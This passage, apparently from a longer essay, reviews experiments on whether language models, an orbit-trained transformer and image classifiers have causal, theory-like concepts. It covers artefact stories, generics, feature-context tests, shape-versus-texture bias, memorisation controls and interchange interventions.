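*Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs* (Musker and Pavlick, 2024) tested something closer to a causal graph. It used stories about mops, pencils and whistles from a 2004 experiment by Sergio Chaigneau and colleagues. In one story, Jane makes an object for wiping up spills by tying thick cloth to a stick. John later finds it and presses it against some spilt water. Other versions spoil one part of the story, for example by replacing the cloth with plastic bags.

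In the causal graph for these stories, an object's history affects the outcome only through the object's structure, and the user's goal affects it only through his actions. Once we know that the object is a stick with thick cloth on the end, it should hardly matter why Jane made it. The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were of how likely it was that John had wiped up the water, or that the pencil or whistle had done its job. The table shows how much each change lowered them.

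| What the story spoils | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3 | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why someone made the object | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 | −0.3 |
| The user's goal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| The user's actions | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| The object's structure | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

GPT-4's answers were very close to people's. GPT-3 gave an object's history more weight than its structure, which makes little sense if history matters only through its effect on structure. GPT-4 also resembled people when rating whether it was appropriate to call the object a mop, a pencil or a whistle. Problems with the object's structure lowered these ratings more than anything else did, by 2.5 points for GPT-4 and 2.7 for people. The study covered only three kinds of object, so it can't show that GPT-4 understands most artefacts this way.

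This also doesn't test the causal-status effect, in which people give more weight to a cause than to its effects. There seem to be few or no direct tests of that effect in language models. An obvious test would be to describe the same invented animal to a model several times, changing only which features cause which, and check whether its judgements of membership change as the students' did for shrimp.

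### Bears with hormones and planes with broken engines

Researchers have more recently studied induction, the use of a category to infer something new about its members. In a 2002 experiment, Susan Gelman and colleagues told four-year-olds and adults that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had an unfamiliar property. Participants were most willing to infer that a particular bear had the property after "all bears" and least willing after "some bears". The plain statement about "bears", which linguists call a generic, fell in between.

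*Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeated this with models that take both images and text. The models first had to show that they could recognise the categories and interpret "all" and "some" correctly. Only two of the ten passed, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. Both then showed the human pattern across 100 categories, with and without pictures. The properties were invented, such as being "daxable" or having "the T9 hormone", so the models could not have learned about them in training.

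To look for the pattern inside the larger model, Padmanabhan and colleagues added sentences with nearly the same meaning but different wording, such as "every bear" for "all bears". In the middle layers, the activations grouped sentences by meaning more than by wording. This is good evidence that the model represents how widely a statement applies, but it doesn't show whether the model represents causes, because a person can know that all bears have a hormone without knowing what the hormone does.

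Theory-theorists are interested in generics because the number of category members with a property doesn't explain which generics people accept. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only adult females do, but reject "ducks are female", although at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. According to *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), such judgements come from how people represent categories, and it is unclear whether language models rely on the same factors.

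A test in *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) comes closer to testing causal knowledge, although the paper doesn't present it that way. Airplanes are fast, and so are red airplanes, but airplanes with broken engines are not. Someone who knows that engines make airplanes fast can work this out, but a list of typical features would give them no reason to treat paint and engines differently.

They tested ten sizes of Pythia, a family of models from 2023, and two of the newer OLMo 3 on 199 pairs of a category and a feature. Their measure was

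G = log P(feature) − log P(most likely next word)

If a model gives "fast" a probability of 0.2 and the most probable next word 0.4, G is log(0.2/0.4), or about −0.69. If the model understood the example, G should be higher for airplanes with strong engines than for airplanes in general, and lower for airplanes with broken engines.

Models of every size struggled to adjust to the context, especially when it weakened or contradicted the usual feature. Contexts that should have strengthened the feature were also difficult. On that comparison, the smallest Pythia model succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time, but the largest OLMo 3 model succeeded only 49.7 per cent, which is about chance. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise the basic statement more strongly.

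The measure may be part of the reason. G can't rise above 0, which it reaches when the feature is already the model's most likely next word. A large model that already ranks "fast" first after "airplanes are" can't get a higher G for airplanes with strong engines, so it fails the comparison. This doesn't explain the trouble with broken engines, where G can still fall, so that result counts more against the view that these models have a theory of airplanes.

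### Orbits without gravity

A network can predict well without causal knowledge, as an example from astronomy shows. Johannes Kepler found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. A planet four times as far from the sun as Earth therefore takes eight Earth years to complete an orbit, since 4³ = 8² = 64. This calculation uses no information about forces.

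Newton's law of gravity explains the rule. For a circular orbit, the acceleration towards the sun is proportional to distance divided by the square of the year. For the distant planet, that is 4/64, or 1/16 of Earth's, so at four times the distance the pull is 16 times weaker. The orbits already contained the evidence for the law, but we can also use the law to predict what would happen if something knocked the planet off course, which we couldn't do with a table of past orbits.

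In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on planetary orbits and asked whether it had learned this law. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), it was about the size of GPT-2 and had 20 billion tokens of training data. It predicted the planets' paths very accurately. Vafa and colleagues then used what they call an inductive bias probe, in which they gave the network a small amount of information about a new task and observed how it filled in the rest. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, its answers should have tended towards the forces given by Newton's law.

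It did not. When they searched for a formula that matched the forces it predicted, they found a nonsensical law. They also report that models that scored higher on these probes performed better when adapted to new tasks that depended on the same underlying laws, so the difference has practical effects.

Labelling one of this network's directions "gravity" would be misleading even if the direction correlated well with the force. A more accurate explanation would probably be that the network continues orbits in ways that resemble those in its training data, though this leaves open which resemblances matter.

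The network in this experiment learned only from orbits, so the result does not show that language models, which are trained on physics textbooks, lack Newton's law. Other networks seem to have inferred hidden causes from prediction alone. Piantadosi and Hill point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Although it was never shown a zinc ion, it often correctly arranged the parts of a protein around the place where one belongs. A network's built-in assumptions may matter as much as its data, a possibility that *From Kepler to Newton* investigates.

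### Elephant skin on a cat

Image classifiers provide the best-known evidence that networks sort things by surface features. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the period, the figure was 22 per cent. A direction that seems to represent "elephant" in such a network might therefore represent wrinkled grey skin.

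Later work has weakened this conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues raised the figure for ResNet-50 to 81 per cent by training it on pictures with altered textures. In 2023 a Google model with 22 billion parameters reached 87 per cent. In 2025 Tom Burgert and colleagues questioned the original interpretation, because a picture with conflicting shape and texture shows which of the two a network favours but not how much it relies on either. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that the older classifiers relied mostly on small-scale shapes.

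Relying on shape makes a network's mistakes more like ours, but it doesn't give the network a theory. Keil's raccoon looked like a skunk after its operation, and the older children still thought it was a raccoon. A classifier given only an image of the finished animal has no basis for that answer, whichever visible features it uses. So for most image classifiers, a set of visual examples is probably the right kind of explanation, if the label describes what the examples share.

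### Could the answers be memorised?

Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of many of these experiments. Keil's raccoon appears in textbooks, and the stories about mops date from 2004. If a model repeats a published answer, that isn't evidence about its concepts.

The simplest way to check whether a model is repeating known answers is to write new problems. The conference paper *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) did this with problems in which someone has to replace a missing tool with an unusual object, such as using a table tennis racket to dig a hole. GPT-3.5 solved 38.7 per cent of the problems and people solved 85.8 per cent. GPT-4o solved 85.0 per cent when it reasoned step by step, about the same as people. It was probably not repeating known answers, although its training data may have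 included many descriptions of rackets and spades.

If models had memorised the original results for the task with two causes, they would have copied people's mistakes, and most models did not. A model might instead have learned about explaining away from statistics textbooks. That would still be causal knowledge if the model could apply it to new cases, just as it is for students who learn it from textbooks.

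A more serious worry is that models rely on facts about the topic instead of the causal links in the prompt. In the 2025 comparison, the fitted strengths of the two causes differed by 0.12 for the average person but by at least 0.45 for the models, which suggests that the models were using outside facts about economies or the weather. The 2026 study found no significant differences between topics. Both results could be right, because the later test compared the overall spread of answers. A model could treat the first cause as stronger in one topic and the second as stronger in another without changing that spread much.

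Dettki and colleagues also replaced the names of the variables with random strings of ten characters, such as "u8jzPde0Ig", and added irrelevant sentences to some prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in every condition, while other models changed theirs considerably. No people did the version with random strings, so we don't know how their answers would compare. But it is hard to see how a model could do the task from memorised facts about the variables when their names are meaningless.

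Testing a model on meaningless strings controls for memorized text, but it also removes the causal knowledge that the theory-theory is about. A model that reasons well about such strings may have no causal knowledge of flu. If it is asked about flu instead, it may answer by repeating sentences from a medical website. Neither kind of test alone can show that the concept FLU depends on causal knowledge.

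Teaching a network an invented category during training would avoid both problems. Mun and colleagues trained a small model, with 68 million parameters, on children's stories with added facts about two fictional groups, including "pezzdens", which are fast. Repeating a bare statement such as "pezzdens are fast" made the model less flexible, while mixing examples, exceptions and informative contexts made it more flexible. To test causal knowledge, researchers could train two such models on the same features but describe opposite causes. If the models then differed in which unusual pezzdens they still classified as pezzdens, the difference would have to come from what they had learned about the causes.

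### What behaviour can show about structure

Even a perfect set of answers doesn't show how a network produced them. A causal graph can fit a model's eleven answers closely, but so could a table of those answers. Dettki partly addressed this by fitting the graph to ten of the answers and using it to predict the eleventh. The graph predicted up to 99 per cent of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers this way, so the model's answers are consistent with one another. This rules out an arbitrary table, but the model could still be using a process that gives the same answers as a causal graph without containing one.

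Musker and Pavlick are also reluctant to treat success on a psychological test as proof of human-like processing. One set of GPT-3's answers correlated at 0.81 with people's, but Musker and Pavlick found no clear evidence that GPT-3 followed the causal graph. A model's answers can correlate highly with people's if it gets the obvious comparisons right.

The same objection applies to people, since Rehder observed only his students' judgements. Psychologists accepted his evidence because changing the causal links changed those judgements. A theory-theorist who prefers the Inferential Model can also say that she wants to know about the pattern of inferences. If a model reliably makes the right predictions about antiviral drugs and cough suppressants, it treats flu as something with causes and effects, however it stores that knowledge.

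Explaining the network also requires knowing which part of it to describe. Interchange interventions can test a specific proposal. Suppose some part of a language model represents the infection. Copying that part's state from when the model reads a note about an infected patient to when it reads a note about a healthy one should make the model predict both a fever and a cough with higher probability. Copying the state of the part that represents the cough should not make the model predict that an antiviral drug will help.

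An analyst can first edit a few notes to decide whether to look for a causal graph. She could add a negative virus test to one and a successful antiviral treatment to another. If the network's predictions never change as a causal theory of flu would lead her to expect, she has little reason to look for the graph, and a direction with a modest label such as "fever and cough" may be enough to explain the network.
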